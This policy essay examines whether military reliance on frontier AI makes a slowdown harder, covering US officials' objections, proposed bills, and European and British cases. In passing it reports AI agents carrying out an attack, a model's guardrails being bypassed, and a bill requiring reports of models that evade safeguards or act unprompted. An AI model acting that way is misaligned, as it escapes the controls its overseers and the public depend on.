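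In November, Amodei outlined legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This is also the government's main objection to a pause, though Amodei is the most prominent advocate of slowing down.

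### How officials answered

President Trump rejected the idea within a day. He wanted to keep the American lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He acknowledged that some guardrails were possible but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". He also called the campaign a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). The next day he told a conference by phone that the danger was "a hoax" and that robots would not take over the world (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

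David Sacks, the investor who shaped much of the administration's AI policy, attacked the companies' motives. He said Amodei's proposal smacked of "regulatory capture", in which an established company shapes the rules to hold back its rivals. He also said Anthropic was worried about being sued if its products enabled a damaging cyberattack. In an interview reported in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said fears about AI were "becoming a panic".

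Sacks also objected on economic grounds. A draft safety bill by Anthropic, circulating in Congress in October, treated any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations as a frontier model. Sacks wrote that this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He has a point about fixed thresholds, since smaller companies can later afford training runs that only the largest can afford today. But he was not defending unlimited development, as he said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies.

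Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic engineer, wrote in a post viewed more than 150 million times that AI insiders believe the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Pentagon's best-known response came from Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, two days before Amodei's essay. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reports that Michael dismissed such warnings as a "doom loop" fed by fear of change, and that he thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with the government could reduce the harms.

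Michael, who led the Pentagon's adoption of AI, said that the Pentagon needs to use software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way". He was objecting to the conditions Anthropic had put on its models. Despite his role, he did not argue that the military could not accept a slowdown, and the Pentagon could object to a supplier's restrictions just as firmly if no new models were ever trained.

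| Objection | Who raised it in 2026 | What it was aimed at |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry with China | Trump; the Pentagon's AI chief | A slowdown |
| The danger is exaggerated | Trump, Sacks, Michael | A slowdown and new rules |
| The companies want to hold back rivals | Sacks | A slowdown and new rules |
| Harm to business and growth | Trump, Sacks | New rules |
| Military need | Michael, officials at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Limits on military use; the loss of one supplier |

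Rivalry with China and disbelief in the danger are the main reasons officials give for opposing limits on AI. An official who thinks the danger is imaginary can oppose a slowdown without expecting it to cause any military loss, because they see no benefit in slowing down. Sacks mostly expressed distrust of the companies, and Trump shared some of it. He asked when industry leaders had ever called for rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

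Officials cited reliance on a model in one case, when the NSA argued for keeping Anthropic's Mythos. They wanted an exception to the ban on Anthropic, not faster AI development.

These categories overlap somewhat. When Trump says that the winner in AI wins, he presumably means military power as well as trade and prestige. But that reflects fear of a rival's future models rather than reliance on current ones.

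Sacks also told the companies that he would support their decision to slow down if their unreleased models were scary enough, and that they needed nobody's permission. One of the administration's closest advisers would be unlikely to say this if the administration believed that the armed forces needed the next generation of models. But Sacks doesn't speak for the Pentagon, and he may not have expected any company to slow down.

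Public statements are also limited evidence. Officials may prefer to talk about China because admitting that the military can't do without a commercial product sounds weak. Some of the reasoning is also secret, and Singh notes that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy came with a classified annex. But officials don't always hide their reliance on a model, since the NSA officials' argument became public within months.

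### Rejecting a slowdown while building controls

The administration's actions in 2026 were less hostile to restrictions than its statements. On June 2, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary national security reviews of frontier models and ruled out mandatory licensing before release, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). Later that month, his government forced Anthropic to take two of its newest models offline.

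PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told White House officials that researchers had found a way past the guardrails of Fable 5, one of the two models. The Commerce Department then ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. Anthropic disabled the models altogether, presumably because it couldn't quickly check who was a foreign national. The government used export control law because it had no safety law for AI. According to Mills, the United States had never before applied such controls directly to a model's weights. The ban lasted a couple of weeks.

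Earlier in June, news outlets had reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA on offensive cyber operations. The government was therefore relying on the company for sensitive military work when it took the company's best public models off the market. The order as reported would have let American staff at the NSA keep using the models, so officials didn't have to choose between safety and military use. But they did restrict frontier AI on national security grounds, which suggests that national security concerns don't always favor more AI.

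On September 29, Trump signed an order that replaced the government's term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), and the White House published a voluntary accord with the industry. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President JD Vance stressed that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Yet the accord recommended steps similar to the embedded evaluators that Amodei had proposed, and the White House agreed with China that month to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed both. The administration had called his concerns a hoax, but it partly supported two of his three proposed steps.

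The controls became stricter in the fall. In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By mid-October the administration was running what *The Many Open Questions* (Conner (2026)) calls a de facto licensing system for AI models. It had not published the rules, so it was unclear which models they covered and whether companies could share those models with foreign governments. The Force later gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

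None of this amounts to a freeze, since the government can delay a release while letting training continue. An unpublished licensing system could also favor the military by giving it early access. But the administration began deciding which models companies could release in late 2026, when military use of frontier models was higher than ever before. If reliance on these models were making the government more resistant to limits, one would expect fewer limits as military use grew. The summer's cyberattacks and the approaching midterm elections probably explain the change better than anything that happened inside the Pentagon.

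The administration seems mainly to object to limits that others set. It fought Anthropic over who decides how the military may use Claude, rejected a pace that companies would agree on among themselves, and then set up its own approval system. With this system in place, a president who wanted a halt could order one more easily than if he had to start from nothing.

### Would Congress exempt the military?

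Congress had passed no comprehensive AI safety law by early December 2026, though Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in September. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a House bill, introduced soon after OpenAI disclosed an attack by its agents, that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

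*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards; the regulator may limit how fast capabilities grow |
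| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | A license before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a freeze because it would let officials limit the growth of capabilities or training resources. The Commerce Secretary could also issue emergency halting orders almost at once, though most of the bill's other measures would take effect only after 18 months. The bill is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

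In every bill that Hashim and colleagues compare, Commerce has the power to stop a model. They describe no military exemption and no veto for defense officials, but a short comparison could easily leave out a clause in a bill's definitions. It would be surprising if any of these bills became law without a military exemption. American AI rules usually treat national security systems separately, as the White House memo on government purchasing does. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which the United States signed in 2024, excludes national defense.

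The effect of a military exemption would depend on what it allowed. Letting the Pentagon keep using a model that civilians could no longer buy would not affect a freeze on training, but if companies could train new models for the Pentagon, any developer with a defense contract could ask to continue. Even contracts as small as the 2025 agreements might then become valuable as grounds for that request, whatever their price. An attempt to add an exemption for training would be the clearest sign so far that defense contracts are an obstacle to a halt.

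Congress's defense committees have dealt with frontier AI mostly as a matter of budgets and purchasing. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, they told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on AI more advanced than today's, including artificial general intelligence, and to consider its risks as well as its adoption. This gives a few senior officials a reason both to plan around future models and to study the dangers. Sara Jacobs, who sits on the House Armed Services Committee, is one of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors. She is only one member, but her support shows that a lawmaker can oversee the military and still want officials to be able to stop a model.

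### France protected Mistral before its army used it

Europe offers a useful comparison because its governments opposed limits on AI when their armed forces had barely begun to use frontier models.

In November 2023, the European Union was close to agreement on its AI Act, and the remaining dispute was over general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that opposed binding rules for these models and proposed that companies regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The three governments based their case on innovation and Europe's ability to compete with American companies. France had Mistral, a seven-month-old company in Paris, and Germany had Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and held shares in it, lobbied publicly against strict rules.

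They lost part of the argument, because the December 2023 deal kept binding rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful ones. President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe would regulate things it no longer produced. France and Germany accepted the law in February 2024. Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed European lawmakers who had repeatedly heard about Mistral's independence.

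France tried to protect Mistral from the rules before its military relied on the company. It created a defense AI agency, AMIAD, in 2024. In January 2026, a little over two years after France fought the rules, the Ministry of the Armed Forces announced a framework agreement that lets all of its services use Mistral's models on infrastructure that France controls. Some cooperation may have started before the agreement, but even AMIAD did not exist when France was fighting the rules.

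France first decided that it wanted a successful AI company of its own and later became that company's military customer, which fits the idea of a national champion well. Military considerations may have played some part from the beginning, since a country that values its independence in defense would rather not depend on American software. But that would be planning for future use rather than reliance on something the army already had. The military connection is even weaker for Germany, which defended Aleph Alpha in the same negotiations. The following year, the company largely gave up competing to build the biggest models.

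The American order of June 2026 made Europe's wish for independence easier to understand. It cut off every foreign national, allies included, from two of the best models available. A European ministry that used them would have lost access because of a decision in Washington. European governments that want to avoid this have a reason to protect a domestic developer and to oppose a freeze that would leave their own companies permanently behind. Hsiao reports that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, European governments replied that halting AI was not an option.

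### What the EU's military exclusion covers

Article 2 of the AI Act excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The exclusion covers both public bodies and private companies. In *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, Constantin (2026) concludes from this that a European developer in a dispute like Anthropic's would have no regulator to turn to if it refused a military use, and could rely only on its contract.

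The EU AI Act's exclusion of military systems seems to come from governments guarding their powers against Brussels, rather than from their armies' dependence on AI. The European Commission's first draft, from April 2021, already left out systems for exclusively military use, more than a year before ChatGPT was released and two years before Mistral was founded. National governments widened the wording in 2022 to include defense and national security. The Act justifies the exclusion by the EU's treaties, which make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and governments would have guarded that power whatever the technology.

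The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion considerably. If a company sells the same system to an army and to banks, the Act applies to that system. The rules for general-purpose models work similarly, so Mistral can't avoid them by signing a defense contract while it sells its models to other customers. These rules require developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, but they don't cap the size of a training run.

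The military exclusion would create a gap in a European halt only if a developer built a model solely for military use, which would currently be very expensive for any European army. The exclusion could become a serious loophole if governments started to fund their own training, and the Pentagon's proposed data centers could also matter in that case.

### Britain: several defense deals and a delayed law

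Britain's largest recent agreements are with companies that supply data systems and cloud computing. In September 2025 the Ministry of Defence announced a £400 million contract with Google Cloud for secure computing and a partnership with Palantir worth up to £750 million over five years. In July 2025 the government signed a memorandum with OpenAI that was not legally binding, committed no money, and listed defense and security among the areas where the government might use the company's models.

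Google trains frontier models, but its contract was for a cloud service, and Palantir doesn't train them. These deals could deepen Britain's reliance on American suppliers without giving it much of a stake in the next generation of models. The Pentagon's reliance on Maven is similar, because the frontier model is one replaceable part of that larger system.

Britain was cautious about regulation before it made these agreements. The Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to put binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but delayed the bill after taking office. In February 2025, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. A government spokesperson said the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

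Britain's refusal is one of the few times a European government has named security as a reason for rejecting an AI agreement, but it is weak evidence that governments resist limits on AI for military reasons. The declaration was a broad statement about inclusive and sustainable AI that would have restricted nothing, and the spokesperson complained that it did not address security enough, not that it would weaken the armed forces. British ministers also wanted investment and good relations with the new Trump administration, and either aim would explain both the refusal and the delayed bill.

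### Which came first

In all three countries where the order is reasonably clear, the government resisted limits on AI before its military used the technology heavily. The Pentagon rejected a pause in 2023, before it had any frontier model on its classified networks. France fought the EU's AI rules in 2023 and signed its general agreement with Mistral in 2026. Britain put off its AI law before it announced the deals of September 2025, although its Ministry of Defence was already a Palantir customer on a smaller scale.

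Military reliance therefore can't have started the resistance. In the United States, the main cause seems to be rivalry with China, along with a president who doesn't believe in the danger. In France and Germany, it was the desire for a domestic industry. Semafor's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship repair tour in DC* reports that the administration already saw Anthropic as a drag on the American lead over China in December 2025, the month GenAI.mil opened. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) reports that Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture two months earlier, in October.

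Reliance could still strengthen a resistance that began for other reasons, and three years is a short time to see that happen, but the signs so far are faint. Trump's arguments in September 2026 were about the same rival and would have made equal sense in 2023. Since 2023, however, China's government has had a chance to respond to a specific American proposal, and it was no keener. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry attacked Amodei's essay, which had also asked Washington to stop selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Asking a rival to slow down and accept tighter export controls at the same time gives it little reason to agree, and each refusal gives officials in Washington another argument against slowing alone.

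## Which measurements would show that dependence is becoming hard to reverse?

The most direct measurement would come from an exercise in which military units did their normal work without any commercial frontier models. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the results of one, so outsiders have to infer the answer from budgets, contracts, user counts and occasional lawsuits. On that evidence, the Pentagon uses commercial models inside operational systems but could probably still manage without them.

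### What public records leave out

The Pentagon explains each budget request to Congress line by line in its budget justification books. Readers can use them to see when a program moves from one-time to yearly funding, which suggests that officials mean to keep it. Purchases of models are hard to find in the books because they are usually a small part of a larger program. Congress can also reject a request.

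Contract records are closer to real spending, but totals that include contract ceilings overstate it. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) counts federal contracts whose descriptions mention AI. The Pentagon accounts for 98.9% of the potential value of the newest group of these contracts.

| Period | Potential value | Obligated | Share obligated |
|---|---|---|---|
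| October 2016 to January 2022 | $355 million | $261 million | 74% |
| January 2022 to September 2023 | $4.6 billion | $675 million | 15% |
| September 2023 to March 2026 | $91.8 billion | $7.2 billion | 8% |

Potential value grew about twice as fast as obligations between the last two periods. Part of the gap may close as agencies place orders, because most of the potential value is in contracts that set a price for each order separately. Denford and colleagues conclude that the government is still experimenting. Their keyword search misses contracts that don't mention AI and counts the full value of contracts in which AI is a minor part.

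USAspending.gov omits prototype agreements such as the 2025 frontier contracts, and the Pentagon's own data on these agreements often doesn't show who did the work. About half of the Pentagon's prototype obligations from 2021 to 2024 went through consortia, groups of companies that a manager represents. The data lists $15.5 billion under one manager, which passed most of it on to others, according to GAO. The Pentagon has agreed to start tracking the standard production contracts that grow out of prototypes. If it does, outsiders may be able to see when a trial of a model becomes an ongoing purchase.

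A model can also reach the military through another company's contract. GAO's *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026) notes that vendors, rather than agencies, sometimes initiate the use of AI. Claude reached Maven's users through Palantir, so a count of only Anthropic's own contracts would have missed Claude's best-known military use. Such a count can also miss models supplied through a cloud provider's contract.

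Contract notices give a maximum value and a sentence or two about the purpose. Freedom-of-information requests can produce the actual terms, but slowly. The Intercept had to sue to get the 2025 contracts, and received heavily redacted copies about fourteen months after the companies signed most of them. The government can be just as secretive about small, unclassified jobs. 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages* describes how a request about a $109,490 payment to the AI company Ask Sage produced page after page of solid black.

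Claims about usage come from officials who have reasons to want high numbers, since usage partly decides their funding. In the Department of War's January 2026 strategy, Hegseth called adoption rates "decisive variables". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he also wanted measures of how quickly offices deploy AI to become "the new benchmarks for programs across the department". These figures track how fast AI spreads, but they would be the same whether or not staff could easily go back to working without it. Warren complained in July that the Pentagon had offered only the quantity of use as evidence of success, but she didn't ask in any of her letter's ten questions what units would do if the models became unavailable.

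Auditors can see more than the public, but even the Pentagon's research office estimates that it knows only 70% to 80% of what the armed services are developing in AI and several other fields, according to a Washington Times (2026) report on a GAO study. Court filings are the best public record of how hard a supplier is to replace, because officials have to defend their claims before a judge. But those filings exist only because Anthropic sued, and they cover the loss of only one company.

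### Five stages of reliance

The table divides reliance into five stages, each with a test that an outsider or an auditor could apply.

| Stage | Test | Pentagon in December 2026 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial use | Staff try models under agreements that the Pentagon can let lapse | Reached | Very high |
| Routine office use | A large share of staff choose to use models on most working days | Partly reached | Fairly high |
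| Use inside operational systems | Commercial models run in systems that units use in real operations | Reached | High |
| No workable fallback | Units could not do essential tasks if all commercial frontier models were gone | Probably not reached, except perhaps in a few units | Low |
| Plans that assume stronger models | A plan needs abilities that current models lack, by a set date | No clear public case | Low |

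The stages need not come in this order. A planner can count on next year's models while every unit still has a good fallback. The most important plans for a freeze on training are those that assume stronger models will be available.

The 2025 contracts show that the Pentagon has reached the **trial use** stage. It would fall below this stage only if it let those contracts lapse in mid-2027 and also abandoned the agreements it signed with eight companies in May 2026.

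**Routine office use.** A Pentagon official estimates that about one in six staff use generative AI nearly every day, though some of them have been ordered to. Usage after a mandate or a discount ends will be a better measure of dependence. If daily use then rose towards half the workforce, the Pentagon would clearly have reached the stage of routine use. A sharp fall would suggest that many people had never needed the tools.

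**Use inside operational systems.** The main evidence is Maven, along with press reports that the military used Claude in the war with Iran. CBS News also reported that a March 2026 memo by the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, required commanders to remove Anthropic's AI from key systems, including those for nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defense and cyber warfare. Officials may have listed these systems as places to check, so the memo does not prove that Claude ran in all of them. The Pentagon would move back a stage if it removed language models from Maven and its other operational systems and kept those systems running.

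Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, argues in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Horowitz, that the United States "cannot easily walk away from" commercial AI and that the government can't replicate the technology. He knows the agencies well, but this is his judgment rather than a measurement.

Some alternatives are certainly gone. Maven replaced several older analysis systems, and the Air Force decided to retire its own chatbot. The law also rules out the best freely downloadable models, an obvious stopgap, because they are Chinese. Congress has barred the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek and from certain countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

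The evidence that a fallback still exists is mostly indirect. Staff did their jobs without GenAI.mil until a year ago, and Maven would probably still be much faster than older methods if it lost its language models. Neither fact shows much about whether small specialist units have a fallback, such as the National Security Agency teams that argued to keep Anthropic's Mythos.

One measure of dependence is the number of exemptions that let Pentagon units keep using Claude beyond the deadline. Davies's memo allowed exemptions only for critical missions where "no viable alternative exists", and units had to submit a plan for managing the risk, according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). Counting them would show how many units could not replace one company's model. If the Pentagon asked units the same question about all commercial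 frontier models together, the answers would show whether they had a fallback. The memo and the administration's 2025 review of SpaceX's contracts are both precedents for this kind of assessment.

The Pentagon would count as having reached this stage if it failed an exercise conducted without AI models, decided to cut analysts' jobs because AI does their work, or decided to stop teaching the manual methods. A successful exercise, or a funded requirement to keep people trained in those methods, would be good evidence that it had not.

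One measurement is whether agencies' plans assume stronger models. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, tells national security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available "without delay" and calls for a roadmap of computing facilities to support "next-generation AI systems". Like Hegseth's 30-day rule, the memorandum commits agencies to keep up with the frontier, but it doesn't state what a future model must be able to do or when.

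An Army plan to replace its network analysts with AI agents by 2028 would be a sign of dependence that is hard to reverse if current models could not do the job and the Army had already stopped recruiting analysts. No such plan is public, but the January strategy and the June memorandum both provide for classified annexes, which could contain one, so confidence on this point is low. Even a plan would need some discounting, because the Pentagon might not carry it out. The January strategy was the Pentagon's third for accelerating AI in four years, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), and it repeated a four-year-old goal of making military data centrally available.

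### When reliance becomes a political obstacle

Reliance makes a halt harder only if officials or lawmakers act on it. One sign would be defense officials telling Congress that a proposed limit would end particular missions. Opponents of a slowdown still mostly talk about rivals rather than reliance.

Officials describe the models as vital, but the Pentagon did so while expelling the company that supplied them. In March 2026, it said it would not let a supplier restrict "the lawful use of a critical capability", according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

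In the June memorandum, Trump promised a supply chain "that cannot be severed in times of conflict". The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system the military depends on. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. An agency that cannot spare such a company may grant a waiver of up to a year, and its head must report the waiver in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. Repeated waivers for the same company would be an official admission that the agency cannot replace it, though the public might never see the waivers.

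Because this is a policy and not a law, a later president could rescind it, just as Trump used it to rescind Joe Biden's memorandum on the same subject. It also depends on Congress for money. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who assessed it alongside Nguyen, found more continuity with Biden's policy than change. This policy is aimed at suppliers and adversaries, so it would not stop Congress from freezing the training of new models.

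A law guaranteeing supply would be much harder to undo. The December text of the 2027 defense authorization act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, includes several such guarantees for aircraft, with sections on a minimum inventory of P-8A patrol planes, limits on cutting the number of MQ-9 drones, and a longer ban on retiring the F-22. Congress agreed in 2009 to stop buying the F-22 but still forbids the Air Force to give it up. Similarly, a law for AI might forbid the Pentagon to withdraw the models it already uses while still allowing a freeze on training. A law that required a steady supply of new models would be a far more serious obstacle to a freeze.

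Lawmakers who oversee the military have so far moved the other way. In October 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to require federal safety standards and independent testing for AI, according to Johnson (2026), *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*. Rounds, a Republican, sits on the Armed Services Committee. The two senators also wanted agencies to use more AI to defend against cyberattacks, so lawmakers can evidently want both more AI in government and limits on it.

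### What the October 2026 Senate bill would reveal

Two other members of that committee, Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand, proposed a bill in October that would make large AI contractors report on their security. It would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more and give the defense secretary 180 days to write the rules (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

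| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Report serious security incidents, such as theft of a model's weights | 72 hours after discovery |
| Report important weaknesses or worrying behavior in a model | 7 days after finding that the problem is material |
| Certify that all information given to the Pentagon is still accurate and complete | At least every 90 days |

Companies would also have to disclose who has access to their models' weights and training, any sabotage or unauthorized access, and cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without a prompt. Officials would learn a lot from these disclosures about whether a supplier is safe.

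The bill would reveal much less about dependence. Its most useful provision here is a duty to report suspected incidents that affect a model's availability. If the Pentagon compared those reports with what its units did during each outage, it would have a series of small natural experiments. But Vincent mentions no duty to report which missions use a model or whether they have a tested fallback. Adding a question about this to the reporting form could fill that gap.

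The $100 million threshold could also exclude the companies it is meant to cover. All four companies with 2025 frontier contracts would meet it if the rules counted contract ceilings, but none would if the rules counted only the small sums the Pentagon first obligated. A developer whose model reaches the military inside another company's product might also escape the duties.

The reports would go to the Pentagon, not the public. Gillibrand's earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026), would have involved Congress more by requiring the secretary to notify the Armed Services Committees of AI incidents within seven days, according to a summary by PolicyRisk, a legislation tracker. A weaker House proposal, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would only have the Pentagon issue voluntary guidance and report to Congress by July 2028. The October bill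 will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless lawmakers pass it or attach it to another law first.

### False alarms and missed warnings

Anthropic's case is a good test of the five stages because it shows that operational use alone does not prove dependence. Claude ran inside Maven, but the Pentagon could still drop the company because there was an alternative.

Delays can also wrongly suggest that a department is struggling to stop using a product. The Pentagon first gave its offices until early September to remove Anthropic's products, then issued a nearly identical memo on April 2 that moved the deadline to September 29, Breaking Defense reported. The new memo came a week after a judge blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, and it no longer contained that description. The Pentagon may have reissued the order simply to make it easier to defend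 in court.

Large contracts produce similar false alarms, as the Army's headset agreement did before the Army cut it back. Counting the money actually obligated instead of the contract ceiling would avoid many of these, but the warning would come later.

Missed warnings are more worrying, because dependence can grow without any new contract. An office may stop teaching a skill, or the last people who know the old method may retire, while the Pentagon pays the same small amount for the same model. Reliance can also begin before the records show it. The National Security Agency had reportedly begun to use Mythos within weeks of its announcement, whereas a budget request takes about a year to become an appropriation. To catch such cases, an auditor would have to visit the units most likely to be affected, starting with cyber and targeting teams.

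A deeper objection is that military spending may just follow what AI can do. As models improve, every customer buys more of them, and officials become more convinced that AI is vital. Contracts and resistance to a halt would then rise together even if neither caused the other. We can't settle this with the contract data. Adjusted for the different lengths of the two periods, federal AI obligations grew about sevenfold from the second group of contracts in the table to the third. Denford and colleagues cite a forecast that worldwide AI spending will grow 44% in 2026 alone. Government spending has probably grown faster than the market, but it started from very little, and officials may now label work as AI that they once called something else.

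The objection only slightly weakens the indicator as a warning, since a military that adopts a model because it works well will find it harder to give up. Testing whether a unit has a fallback also avoids the problem, because the test measures what the unit would lose without the model, whatever led the unit to adopt it. Spending figures don't avoid the problem, and they may become less informative over time. If developers keep cutting the price of a given level of ability, the Pentagon could spend less on models each year while relying on them more.
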